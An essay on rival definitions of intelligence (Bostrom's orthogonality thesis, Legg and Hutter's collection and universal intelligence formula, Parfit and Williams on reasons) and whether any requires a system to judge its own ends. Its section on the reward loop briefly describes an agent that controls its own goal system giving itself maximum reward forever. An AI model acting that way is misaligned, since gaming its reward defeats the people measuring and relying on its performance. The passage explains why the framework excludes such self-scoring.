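# Rival definitions of machine intelligence and whether any of them requires judging ends

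## What it would mean for a definition of intelligence to be normative

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as success at reaching goals across a wide range of environments. Stuart Russell defines it as running the best program that a machine of limited power can run. François Chollet ties it to how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and Pei Wang to how a system adapts when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. These definitions differ in substance, so a program that plays superb chess but can learn nothing else may do well on Russell's definition and badly on Chollet's.

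All four definitions involve goals, since a system has to succeed at something or adapt to something. It is less clear whether an intelligent system must also be able to judge whether its goal is worth pursuing. People can be brilliant at getting what they want and still want something pointless or terrible, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is a failure of reason. For machines, the answer depends partly on what we mean by calling a definition of intelligence "normative", a word with several meanings that are easy to confuse.

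### Ends, means and reasons

A final goal, or end, is what a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The machine would seek electricity, spare parts and a good map of the beaches, but only because they would help it count. To decide what a machine's goals are, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses the informal rule that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

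Instrumental rationality is the skill of choosing means to one's ends. Bostrom describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses a case from John Broome to illustrate its distinctive kind of failure. A man whose hotel is on fire wants to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. None of his beliefs is false, but his intentions don't fit his end.

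A reason about ends is a consideration that counts for or against having a final goal, apart from the goal's usefulness for other goals. It is a normative reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) contrasts with a motivating reason, one that explains why someone did what she did. The two are easy to confuse with machines, because every change in a program has some explanation. A corrupted memory cell may explain why the sand counter stopped, but it doesn't count in favor of stopping.

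A system can also change its final goals without responding to any reason about ends. Bostrom describes several such cases. A machine might make keeping its promises a final goal so that trading partners will trust it, or it might delete part of its goals because that part is unlikely to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. This is ordinary means-end reasoning in which the machine changes its own goals as a means. Bostrom thinks such reasoning will usually favour leaving final goals alone, because a machine that no longer aims to count sand, for example, will probably count less sand.

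### Three senses of "normative"

"Normative" means, roughly, about how things should be or what is better and worse. A definition of intelligence may count as normative merely because it contains a standard of success, as any definition in terms of performance does. A definition of a good thermostat also contains one, since it ranks thermostats by how closely they hold a set temperature, without addressing whether the room should be warm.

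"Normative" may instead refer to praise. To call someone's answer intelligent is usually to commend it. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for notions such as "courageous" that both describe and evaluate. If "intelligent" is one of them, a speaker who applies it to a machine approves of something about the machine, but this does not imply that the machine must approve or disapprove of anything.

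A definition would be normative in a much more demanding way if it required the system itself to respond to reasons about its ends. A system that did not respond to such reasons would then be less intelligent to that extent, however well it planned. The main question below is whether any definition of machine intelligence includes this requirement.

Instrumental rationality is more than a scoring rule because it applies to the system's own reasoning, requiring that the means the system chooses fit its ends and beliefs. But a system can meet that requirement whatever its ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of instrumental rationality includes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows which button will do it, and intends to press it. His attitudes are perfectly coherent. If what he ought to do depends on what is actually valuable, he ought not to press the button,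 but he couldn't learn that by checking his means against his end.

A definition of intelligence requires a system to question its goals only if a system that never did so would count as less intelligent for that reason. Very capable systems may turn out to question their goals often, because of how people train them or because they learned from human writing, but that would be a fact about the systems, not a requirement of the definition.

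### Bostrom's stipulation and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the best-known definition of intelligence that deliberately leaves out ends. He wanted to know what goals a very capable artificial agent might have, and he proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" he means, roughly, the capacity for instrumental reasoning. He stipulates this meaning because he thinks instrumental rationality is the most relevant concept for working out what different systems would do. A machine might be very powerful even if nobody could justify its conduct, morally or prudentially, and anyone trying to predict its behaviour needs to know about that power.

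He writes that his thesis concerns intelligence and motivation, and he avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept. His example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he minds them as anyone would, but beforehand he would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit stipulates that this indifference is a bare fact about the man and doesn't come from any error. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will suffer it, and that Tuesday is only a conventional division of the calendar.

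Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, meaning open to rational criticism, because the fact that the agony will fall on a Tuesday "is no reason" to prefer it. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit is right, and asks the reader to grant only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man might foresee exactly how much the operation will hurt and plan his week flawlessly around it. He may lack some sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality requires, but on Bostrom's usage this does not make him less intelligent.

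Bostrom's example works best if the man, at each moment, plans well for what he cares about at that moment. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, discusses an interpretation from Sharon Street, who has defended the Tuesday man. If his preferences flip at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the booking, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. A critic could fairly say that a man who keeps sabotaging himself in this way has a problem with planning, and the case would no longer separate ends from means so neatly.

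Bostrom's stipulation that intelligence means instrumental rationality helps him defend the orthogonality thesis against a natural objection, that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover which ends are worth having, be moved by the discovery, and drop its worthless ends. Bostrom has several replies. One draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. But Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he adds that an agent's standing desires might overpower whatever motivation such beliefs supply, that high intelligence might not bring the beliefs with it, or that a machine might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. His definition gives him a shorter reply. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them acts on them, an agent could lack the faculty that grasps them and still have impeccable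 instrumental rationality.

The reply fails if the definition of intelligence includes that faculty, because a sand counter without it would then fall short of the highest intelligence by definition. To defend the thesis, Bostrom would have to show that there are no reasons against counting sand, or none that such a faculty would detect, and this would require a good deal of moral philosophy before he could discuss machines.

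The instrumental definition of intelligence supports the orthogonality thesis but does not fully establish it. Armstrong, who defends a narrower version of the thesis and would have been happy to replace "intelligence" with "efficiency", notes that it is trivially true of a machine built to maximise an explicit utility function, meaning a numerical score for outcomes. Engineers can replace that function without changing the planner. Neural networks and human beings have no separate function to replace, so the thesis still needs an argument in their case. Armstrong also says that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that aims to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that pursued it. His restricted claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any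 of the remaining goals. Someone who denies this must hold that there is a goal for which a highly motivated society, with huge resources and a million years to work, could not design an efficient machine. That is a claim about what people can build, so a definition of "intelligence" cannot settle it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute whether the instrumental notion can also support the rest of Bostrom's case for danger.

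### Whether there are reasons about ends to miss

Bostrom did not need to settle whether a man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes judging ends has to say more, because on some views of reasons there is very little about ends to judge.

Hume held that reason discovers truth and falsehood. He thought a desire does not represent anything and so cannot be false, and that reason can condemn it only when it rests on a false belief. This is why he said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Many scholars read him as denying that there is any practical reason, so that even ignoring the means to one's own ends would break no rule of reason. The milder view now called Humean is that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires.

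In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams (1979) holds that what a person has reason to do depends on her "subjective motivational set", which includes her loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as her desires. Deliberation can change the set. For example, someone who vividly imagines what a hoped-for change would be like may stop wanting it. But Williams doubts that a reason could apply to a person regardless of what is in her set. He uses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, though Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that the family could be right only if Owen could reach the motive by reasoning correctly, whatever his starting point, and Owen has no motive to reason from. On this account, a sand counter whose only final goal is counting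 sand, and who has no false beliefs, has no reason to stop. A judge of ends could only correct factual errors, imagine outcomes more fully and make desires fit together.

Parfit rejects the starting point. He says there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that the reason for acting is seldom the desire itself. If he helps someone, his reason is that the person needs help. On this view, wanting something that is in no respect worth wanting is a kind of mistake, and becoming consistent does not always correct it. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, observes that the Tuesday man could become consistent by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, which would only make him worse. Chappell also imagines an agent with a strong desire to count blades of grass. If desires give reasons simply by being desires, this one gives as strong a reason as an equally strong desire to avoid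 agony, which Chappell finds hard to accept.

If Parfit is right, a system could be excellent at prediction and planning and still miss something. Chappell compares failing to care about what matters with failing to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence. This comparison is probably the most promising way to connect reasons to intelligence, since handling evidence well is plainly part of being intelligent. But it doesn't show that caring about what matters is also part of being intelligent. Bostrom can agree that the grass counter is making a mistake and still deny that it is a failure of intelligence.

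Philosophers still disagree about whether reasons depend on desires. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that people have reasons now to avoid future agony, and replies that a desire-based view can explain them if a reason one will have later gives one a reason now to prepare for it. Chappell answers that this still leaves no reason to *want* to avoid the agony. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, thinks that Parfit's arguments for objective reasons and against subjective ones both fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of internal and external reasons, no single reading of "could be motivated" makes the premises of Williams's argument, as usually reconstructed, plausible without assuming his conclusion.

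Some positions fall in between. In earlier work Smith linked reasons to desires but expected that all agents would end up with the same desires if they had full information and resolved their inner conflicts. On that view even the sand counter might reason its way out of counting sand, so the label "desire-based" is a poor guide to how many reasons an agent could fail to recognize. Christine Korsgaard takes another intermediate position, appealing to the principles that make up a rational agent's conception of who she is.

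### The paired-systems test

One can examine a definition of intelligence without settling any of this. The following sections use a comparison called the paired-systems test, which was devised for this report.

Two machines, a revising counter and a fixed counter, might be counting the sand on Boracay. They have the same final goal, memory and computing power, and are equally good at learning, prediction and planning. Someone tells them that the count is of no use or interest to anybody, and that digging over the beaches is ruining the lives of the people who live beside them. Both take in the information and correctly predict what the residents will do next. The revising counter then stops, while the fixed counter updates its estimate of how likely the residents are to interfere and continues. The harm matters to the example because pointlessness alone may not be an objection to an end.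 Parfit has some affection for pointless ends, and calls a wish that there be parsley on the moon "an excellent whim".

The test is to apply a definition to both machines, see whether their ratings differ, and find out why, since they can differ for irrelevant reasons. If the score is the number of grains counted, the revising counter falls behind as soon as it stops. If the score is the residents' welfare, the revising counter does better, but so would a machine that broke down at the same moment. A definition requires judging ends only if the fixed counter gets a lower rating because it fails to respond to the reason to stop.

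A follower of Williams will say that the revising counter must already have had something else in its motivational set, perhaps a disposition to give weight to harm. The test allows the machines to differ in that disposition, so long as they are alike in the capacities listed, and philosophers can disagree about whether to call it a further desire or a sensitivity to reasons without affecting the result. Others may object that the fixed counter did not fully understand what it heard, so the two were never equals. Bostrom leaves room for this when he allows that full comprehension of moral facts might need a faculty of its own. But the test holds only learning, prediction, planning and resources equal. If a definition counts the missing understanding as part of intelligence, it will rate the fixed counter lower, which is the kind of difference the comparison is meant to reveal.

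### Four ways an end can stand to a system

Much of the confusion about whether intelligent machines "choose their own goals" comes from treating very different arrangements as the same. The following list, which is also original to this report, separates them by what happens to the goal in each.

- An evaluator sets it. A tester scores the counter by how many grains it tallies correctly. The end belongs to the scoring rule, and the machine may contain no representation of it.
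- The system infers it from evidence. The counter starts out unsure whether its owner wants grains or pebbles counted, and works it out from corrections. Its beliefs about the end improve while the end stays the same.
- Experience changes it. After years of moving shells out of the way, the counter comes to collect shells for their own sake. Something caused the shift, and nothing need have justified it.
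- The system revises it for reasons. The counter stops because the harm to the residents counts against the whole enterprise.

A machine can infer what its owner wants without considering whether the wish is a good one. This inference can look a lot like judgement, because the machine asks careful questions and changes course when it hears the answers. But if the owner really does want the beaches dug up, careful inference leads the machine to dig them up. Bostrom makes the same distinction about people, between those who revise their beliefs about their final goals and those who change the goals themselves. His example of a real change is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, though she may not even like children at the time.

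The boundary between experience and reasons is harder to draw, because a reason has to work through some cause. One test is to give the machine both good and bad reasons to stop. A counter that gives up its goal after any sufficiently insistent message is merely pliable. The revising counter has to stop because of the harm to the residents, but keep counting when given a bad reason, such as that sand is worthless on Tuesdays. Some cases remain borderline. When Williams's deliberator pictures a hoped-for change in detail and loses the desire for it, the vividness of the picture is a cause like any other, but its content bears on whether the change was worth wanting.

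## How the definitions collected by Legg and Hutter treat goals

Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered what they believed was the largest set of definitions of intelligence in existence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. They refer to "70-odd" definitions, and their lists contain 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence, including Legg and Hutter themselves. Most entries are a sentence or two taken from a longer work, so they may leave out much of what the author thought. Still, anyone who believed that an intelligent being must judge its own ends could have said so in the definition.

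### Where the goals come from

The table groups the 71 definitions by how they treat ends. The grouping is this report's own, and the counts are approximate because another reader could reasonably put half a dozen entries in different groups.

| Treatment of ends | Collective | Psychologists | AI researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a goal and takes it as given | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Leaves the goal to the person's own wants | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
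| Names adaptation, survival or success in life | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Names abilities, problems or tasks, but no goal | 13 | 20 | 5 | 38 |
| Has wording that may bear on which ends count | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The definitions that take goals as given come mostly from AI researchers. The computer scientist John McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". David Fogel considers a system intelligent if it produces adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments, and Ray Kurzweil adds that an intelligent system makes the best use of limited resources, including time. Ben Goertzel requires "complex goals in complex environments". This restricts how hard the goals are but not whether they are worthwhile, so counting every grain of sand on Boracay would probably qualify.

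James Albus gives goals the most structure, defining success as achieving "behavioral subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal". A system that fits his description can drop a subgoal once it stops helping, but Albus gives it no standard for assessing the ultimate goal. On all these definitions, the fixed counter does at least as well as the revising counter. They tie if an evaluator rates each machine by the goal it has at the time, and the fixed counter wins if the evaluator uses the goal they both started with, because it is still counting.

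The largest group of definitions names no goal. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Edwin Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure. The two counters are alike in learning and planning, so these definitions give no reason to rate them differently. Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" also belongs here, although solving a problem is itself a goal, usually one set by somebody else.

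Definitions of intelligence as adaptation specify an end. Anne Anastasi refers to the abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture", and Kevin Warwick to the ability to sustain a successful life. If a person decides, for good reasons, that something matters more than her own survival or advancement, that decision is not a sign of intelligence under either definition.

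Robert Sternberg alone leaves the choice of goal to the person. He defines what he calls successful intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", within one's society and culture. Some people want good grades and others want to become a very good basketball player or actress, so a tester can't mark down the basketball player for neglecting her homework. *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (Sternberg, 1984) had earlier described intelligent behaviour as purposively adapting to, shaping and selecting environments relevant to one's life. Someone whose surroundings don't suit her can therefore change them or leave, but Sternberg's definition doesn't require her to consider whether her goal is worth pursuing.

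### The apparent exceptions

Hideyuki Nakashima comes closest among the AI researchers to requiring more. He defines intelligence as the ability to process information "properly" in a complex environment, and adds that the criteria of properness "are not predefined". The system acquires them through the processing itself. This excludes criteria that an evaluator fixes in advance, but it leaves open what the criteria apply to. They may apply only to methods, such as ways of telling sand from fragments of shell, in which case the system's end need not change. Even if they apply to ends, Nakashima's wording doesn't require the system to have a good reason for acquiring a new one. A counter that drifts into collecting shells after years of handling them has acquired a new criterion, and so has one that stops counting for the residents' sake.

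George Stoddard's list of the marks of intelligent activities includes "social value" as a separate item from "adaptedness to goal", so a bad end counts against an activity. A swindle could be difficult, complex, economical and original and still fail on social value. The fixed counter fails too, because it keeps digging up the beaches after learning what this does to the residents. But the mark is for the activity, so it would rise if the machine's owner happened to move it to an empty beach where a count would help engineers control erosion, even though the machine had judged nothing. Stoddard requires the activity to be useful, and a system can meet that requirement through someone else's judgement.

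Howard Gardner's definition refers to problems and products "valued within one or more cultural settings". It requires a person to conform to some culture's ends, but not to judge whether the culture is right to value them. A gifted maker of torture instruments therefore counts as intelligent wherever people prize such things, and a dissenter who correctly sees that her culture prizes the wrong things does not count as more intelligent for seeing it.

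The psychologist L. L. Thurstone describes a process that looks more like reflection. The intelligent creature inhibits an instinctive response, revises it by trial and error in imagination, and then acts on the revised version "to the advantage of the individual as a social animal". The imagined trials resemble the deliberation in which Williams's agent pictures an outcome vividly and stops wanting it. But Thurstone judges the revised response by the creature's own advantage. "As a social animal" widens that advantage to include getting on with others, which may lead a selfish person to behave decently but doesn't make the suffering of others a reason in itself. The fixed counter predicts how the residents will interfere and plans around them, so Thurstone's definition gives no clear reason to rate it lower.

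Alfred Binet, who developed early intelligence tests with Théodore Simon, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative", and the ability to adapt oneself to circumstances. In ordinary speech, someone with good sense doesn't spend their life counting sand, so on that reading an agent fixed on counting sand lacks good sense. Binet's other phrases suggest managing practical life well, which is compatible with many different ends. Four more entries mention judgement. In the AllWords Dictionary, it is used to solve problems and adapt to new situations. The Cambridge dictionary's definition is broader, since it includes the ability to "make judgments or have opinions that are based on reason". That could include the opinion that an end is worthless, if reason can support it.

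The same proviso applies to David Wechsler, who defined intelligence partly as the ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Acting purposefully takes only a purpose. Whether thinking rationally takes more depends on the dispute between Hume and Parfit. If Hume is right that reason can fault an end only when it rests on a false belief, the fixed counter thinks as rationally as the revising one. If Parfit is right, and the residents' suffering is a reason to stop regardless of what one wants, the fixed counter may be ignoring something a rational thinker would heed. So Wechsler's definition requires judging ends only if one adds a philosophical premise that it doesn't contain. Even then it might not separate the machines, because the fixed counter could conclude that it ought to stop but keep digging anyway.

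In a 1998 textbook, David Poole and his co-authors describe an intelligent agent as "flexible to changing environments and changing goals". A delivery robot that copes when a dispatcher gives it a new destination is flexible in this sense. The definition doesn't specify why a goal changes, so reprogramming would count. The fixed counter could meet it by counting pebbles equally well after an engineer told it to. Such flexibility can even work against judgement, because a perfectly flexible agent adopts a bad goal as readily as a good one.

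Cyril Burt is the only author in the collection to use the word "moral". He writes that intelligence is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and that in measuring it psychologists try to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". A bored child, for example, may do badly on a test she could have done well. Someone who agrees with Parfit could reply that recognizing that an end is worthless is an intellectual achievement, and Burt's wording doesn't exclude that. But it does exclude requiring an intelligent person to care about what they recognize. Caring may be the only difference between the two counters, since both took in the facts about the residents.

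Unlike Burt, some of the 14 experts in a 1921 symposium on intelligence included non-intellectual qualities such as perseverance (Urbina and Dillon, 2024). But perseverance helps with any goal, and the fixed counter is very persistent.

### From 71 definitions to one sentence

After listing the definitions, Legg and Hutter identify the features they think the definitions share. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment. It concerns whether the agent can "succeed or profit" in pursuing "some goal or objective", and it depends on how well the agent adjusts when its objectives and surroundings change. They combine these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

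Only 15 of the 71 definitions Legg and Hutter collected mention a goal, end, objective, purpose or want, and 10 of those 15 come from AI researchers. None of the 18 collective definitions mentions one.

Legg and Hutter hold that in many cases different definitions, "suitably interpreted", express the same idea in different words. This is plausible for definitions based on adaptation or problem solving, since a creature that adapts succeeds at living and a person who solves a problem has reached a goal of sorts. Terman's abstract thinking and Woodrow's capacity to acquire capacity need a different argument. Legg and Hutter say that features such as learning and understanding are implicit in their own definition, because these capacities enable an agent to succeed in many environments. Their argument makes abilities that some psychologists had treated as intelligence itself into means of achieving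 goals.

That argument doesn't extend to a capacity to judge ends. Learning helps with nearly every goal, so measuring success at goals indirectly measures learning. Sensitivity to reasons against a goal is different, because it makes the revising counter stop. An evaluator who scores the machines by the goal they began with will count that capacity as a defect.

Legg and Hutter's definition also leaves out Stoddard's social value, Gardner's cultural value and Thurstone's advantage to the individual. It doesn't specify whose goals count, which was the distinctive part of Sternberg's definition. In the formal measure based on it, the environment supplies the goals as rewards. Nakashima's criteria fit badly with success at "some goal" because they don't exist until the system has acquired them.

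Leaving out social value is defensible by Legg and Hutter's standards, since they prefer definitions that are concise, precise and general. They also concede that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one. But because they chose what to keep, their definition is weak evidence that the other authors meant the same thing. Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, holds that the existing working definitions are not equivalent and are even incompatible.

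### What a count of definitions can show

Almost none of the definitions in the collection clearly require an intelligent being to judge its ends. Anyone who claims their writers had this ability in mind needs to explain why, over a century of careful thought about intelligence, they hardly ever mentioned it.

These entries are limited evidence, though, because they are not independent. Legg and Hutter tried to trace dictionary definitions to their original sources, but the 2006 Wikipedia entry still lists the abilities to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly" in the same order as an earlier statement signed by 52 experts, so counting both comes close to counting one opinion twice. Leaving out the worth of aims is also weaker evidence than denying that it matters. Burt explicitly excluded the moral, but many of the others may never have considered whether a clever person could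 have a worthless aim.

The definitions also serve different purposes, so a single total of those that mention goals mixes reports of usage with proposals. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Rapaport, 2020) distinguishes forward-looking definitions, which suggest what researchers ought to work on, from backward-looking ones, which are descriptive. A dictionary reports how people use a word. An engineer may be proposing something to build, and it is easier to tell whether a machine works if it has a definite goal. This may be why goals appear in more than half of the AI researchers' definitions and in none of the collective ones.

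The collection also has gaps. It omits one contributor's definition of intellect from the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*: "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". If there are truths about which ends are worth having, someone who missed them could be responding badly by this standard. Adding this definition would hardly change the proportions, but it shows that a definition can bear on ends without mentioning goals.

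James Flynn writes in *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), an exchange with Haier and Sternberg, that Arthur Jensen rejected the concept of intelligence itself because there was no consensus about it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thinks this was a mistake, and that intelligence needs to be defined on two levels, one of which gives scientific theories something to measure.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares definitions of intelligence using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that needs no consensus. Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, they should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory rather than whether it is right. They should judge it by its similarity to the everyday concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness for science and its simplicity. How often people mention something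 in their definitions bears mainly on similarity, and Carnap allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the everyday one. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists had good reason to adopt a concept that didn't. Similarly, Bostrom could exclude the judgement of ends from "intelligence" even if ordinary speakers include it, so long as his narrower concept helps to predict what machines will do.

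### Later surveys and comparisons

Unlike a collection of quotations, a survey can put the same question to everyone. Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reported preliminary results from a survey of professionals in several sectors. They hoped to help create "a unified message" about the goal and definition of AI. In the invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis asked readers to pass it on to anyone who might be interested, and offered to consider publishing respondents' own definitions under their names. People who like defining intelligence were therefore especially likely to answer. Their answers can show which definitions appeal to people interested in the question, but they are a poor guide to how common a view is among researchers.

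In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) started from Legg and Hutter's collection and drew ten criteria from it and other literature. They asked 303 researchers which criteria were relevant to their own use of "intelligence". About 86% chose generalization, and about 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning. Goal achievement came eighth, at 55%, which is surprising because it is central to Legg and Hutter's definition. The wording may explain part of the result. Højer and colleagues described goal achievement as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds narrow, and they listed the ability to handle new situations separately. A respondent could accept Legg and Hutter's whole definition and still choose only generalization and adaptability.

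The survey had no option for judging ends. The objectives were already "defined", and the questionnaire explained reasoning as logical inference, which excludes the broader reading that Wechsler's "think rationally" allows. Thirty-five respondents described their own criteria, often mentioning social and emotional traits, self-awareness, and being alive or conscious. Social traits might include caring about other people's interests, but that is very different from a requirement to revise one's goals for good reasons.

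Opinions also depend on who is asked. In the same survey, 62% of respondents did not believe that any existing test adequately measures intelligence. Decades earlier, Snyderman and Rothman's *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* found that specialists in testing thought tests adequately measured most important elements of intelligence.

Recent attempts to improve on the old definitions mostly avoid judging ends. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reviews published definitions and settles on the maximal capacity to complete novel goals successfully, which can include terrible goals. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes replacing intelligence with generality, defined as a system's expected performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, across tasks drawn from some distribution. Someone still has to decide what counts as performing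 well at each task. Chen compares six definitions, based on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction, and proposes one that combines the ability to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. The fixed counter predicts the residents' behaviour and uses the prediction to go on counting, so it also benefits, unless benefit is judged by an independent standard of what is good for a sand counter.

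*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) addresses goals more directly, though for definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than intelligence as such. The paper scores five families of definitions on how well they could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. One criterion is whether a definition makes clear if autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or graded. Aguilera Briones takes no side among these options and penalizes only definitions that leave this unspecified, because a judge using one can't know whether a system that merely responds to prompts should count.

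On this criterion, definitions based on outperforming humans score low. Those based on replacing workers, on human psychological tests and on Chollet's skill acquisition receive partial scores, because a reader has to infer their position. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework scores high because it grades autonomy separately and doesn't make it a condition of generality. None of the five explicitly requires a system to set its own goals. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that independent raters still need to test the method.

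Setting one's own goals is different from judging them. A machine that picked its final goals by rolling dice would be setting them autonomously, and could pursue them with great skill without ever considering whether they were worth pursuing.

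## Universal intelligence, where the environment supplies the reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments into a formula. To do this, they had to decide how a machine learns its goal and how to add up its success at very different goals.

### The loop of observation, reward and action

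In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player who noticed that they were biased might switch.

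The agent learns its goal from the reward, a signal of "how good the agent's current situation is". Legg and Hutter use this method because it works on animals. Engineers could instead build a goal into each agent, but the agent would then have only that one. Explaining the goal in words would exclude anything without language, and it doesn't work well even on dogs and cats. Every agent has the same goal in the narrow sense of collecting as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense the goal varies, because one environment may reward winning at chess and another counting sand.

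In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), an earlier and shorter paper, Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply the reward is a simplification. They point out that a universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in people this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent, but for convenience they treat that system as part of the environment. They don't give the agent complete control of the goal system, because it could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs, and its score would be meaningless.

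This is a good reason not to let agents score their own performance, but judging one's ends is a different activity. Someone who gives up a career because it harms people may expect to be less satisfied afterwards. Legg and Hutter's framework can't express that difference because its only standard for a goal is the reward.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every environment, added up with more weight on simpler environments:

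Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
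- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen universal computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself that can print it. An environment's weight in the sum halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

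Suppose that E contains only two environments. The sand environment takes 2 bits to describe and rewards counting grains, so its weight is 1/4. The shell environment takes 3 bits and rewards collecting shells, so its weight is 1/8. A flexible agent that learns what each environment rewards scores 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A single-minded agent counts sand in both.

| Agent | Sand environment | Shell environment | Score |
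|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Single-minded | 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20 | 0 × 1/8 = 0 | 0.20 |

The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can compute K for every environment, so a tester could only estimate an agent's score from a sample. Legg and Hutter can still rank some simple agents. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A crude learner that only records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. Chollet objects that this kind of score measures skill rather than intelligence.

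The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had described earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to compute K. It still ranks highest because the definition doesn't account for limits on computing power, which are Russell's main concern. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) expresses an agent's utility as a function of its history, and obtains AIXI by setting that utility equal to the reward from the environment. The most intelligent agent under this definition therefore plans perfectly for whatever the reward tracks, without assessing whether that is worth having.

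### What the two counters score

The single-minded agent in the toy case scores 0.20 instead of 0.25 because it collects no reward in the shell environment. It would also score 0.20 if it had refused to collect shells because hermit crabs needed them, or if it had broken down on arrival. A fixed private goal can lower an agent's score by reducing the reward it collects, but the score doesn't depend on whether the agent had good reasons for missing that reward.

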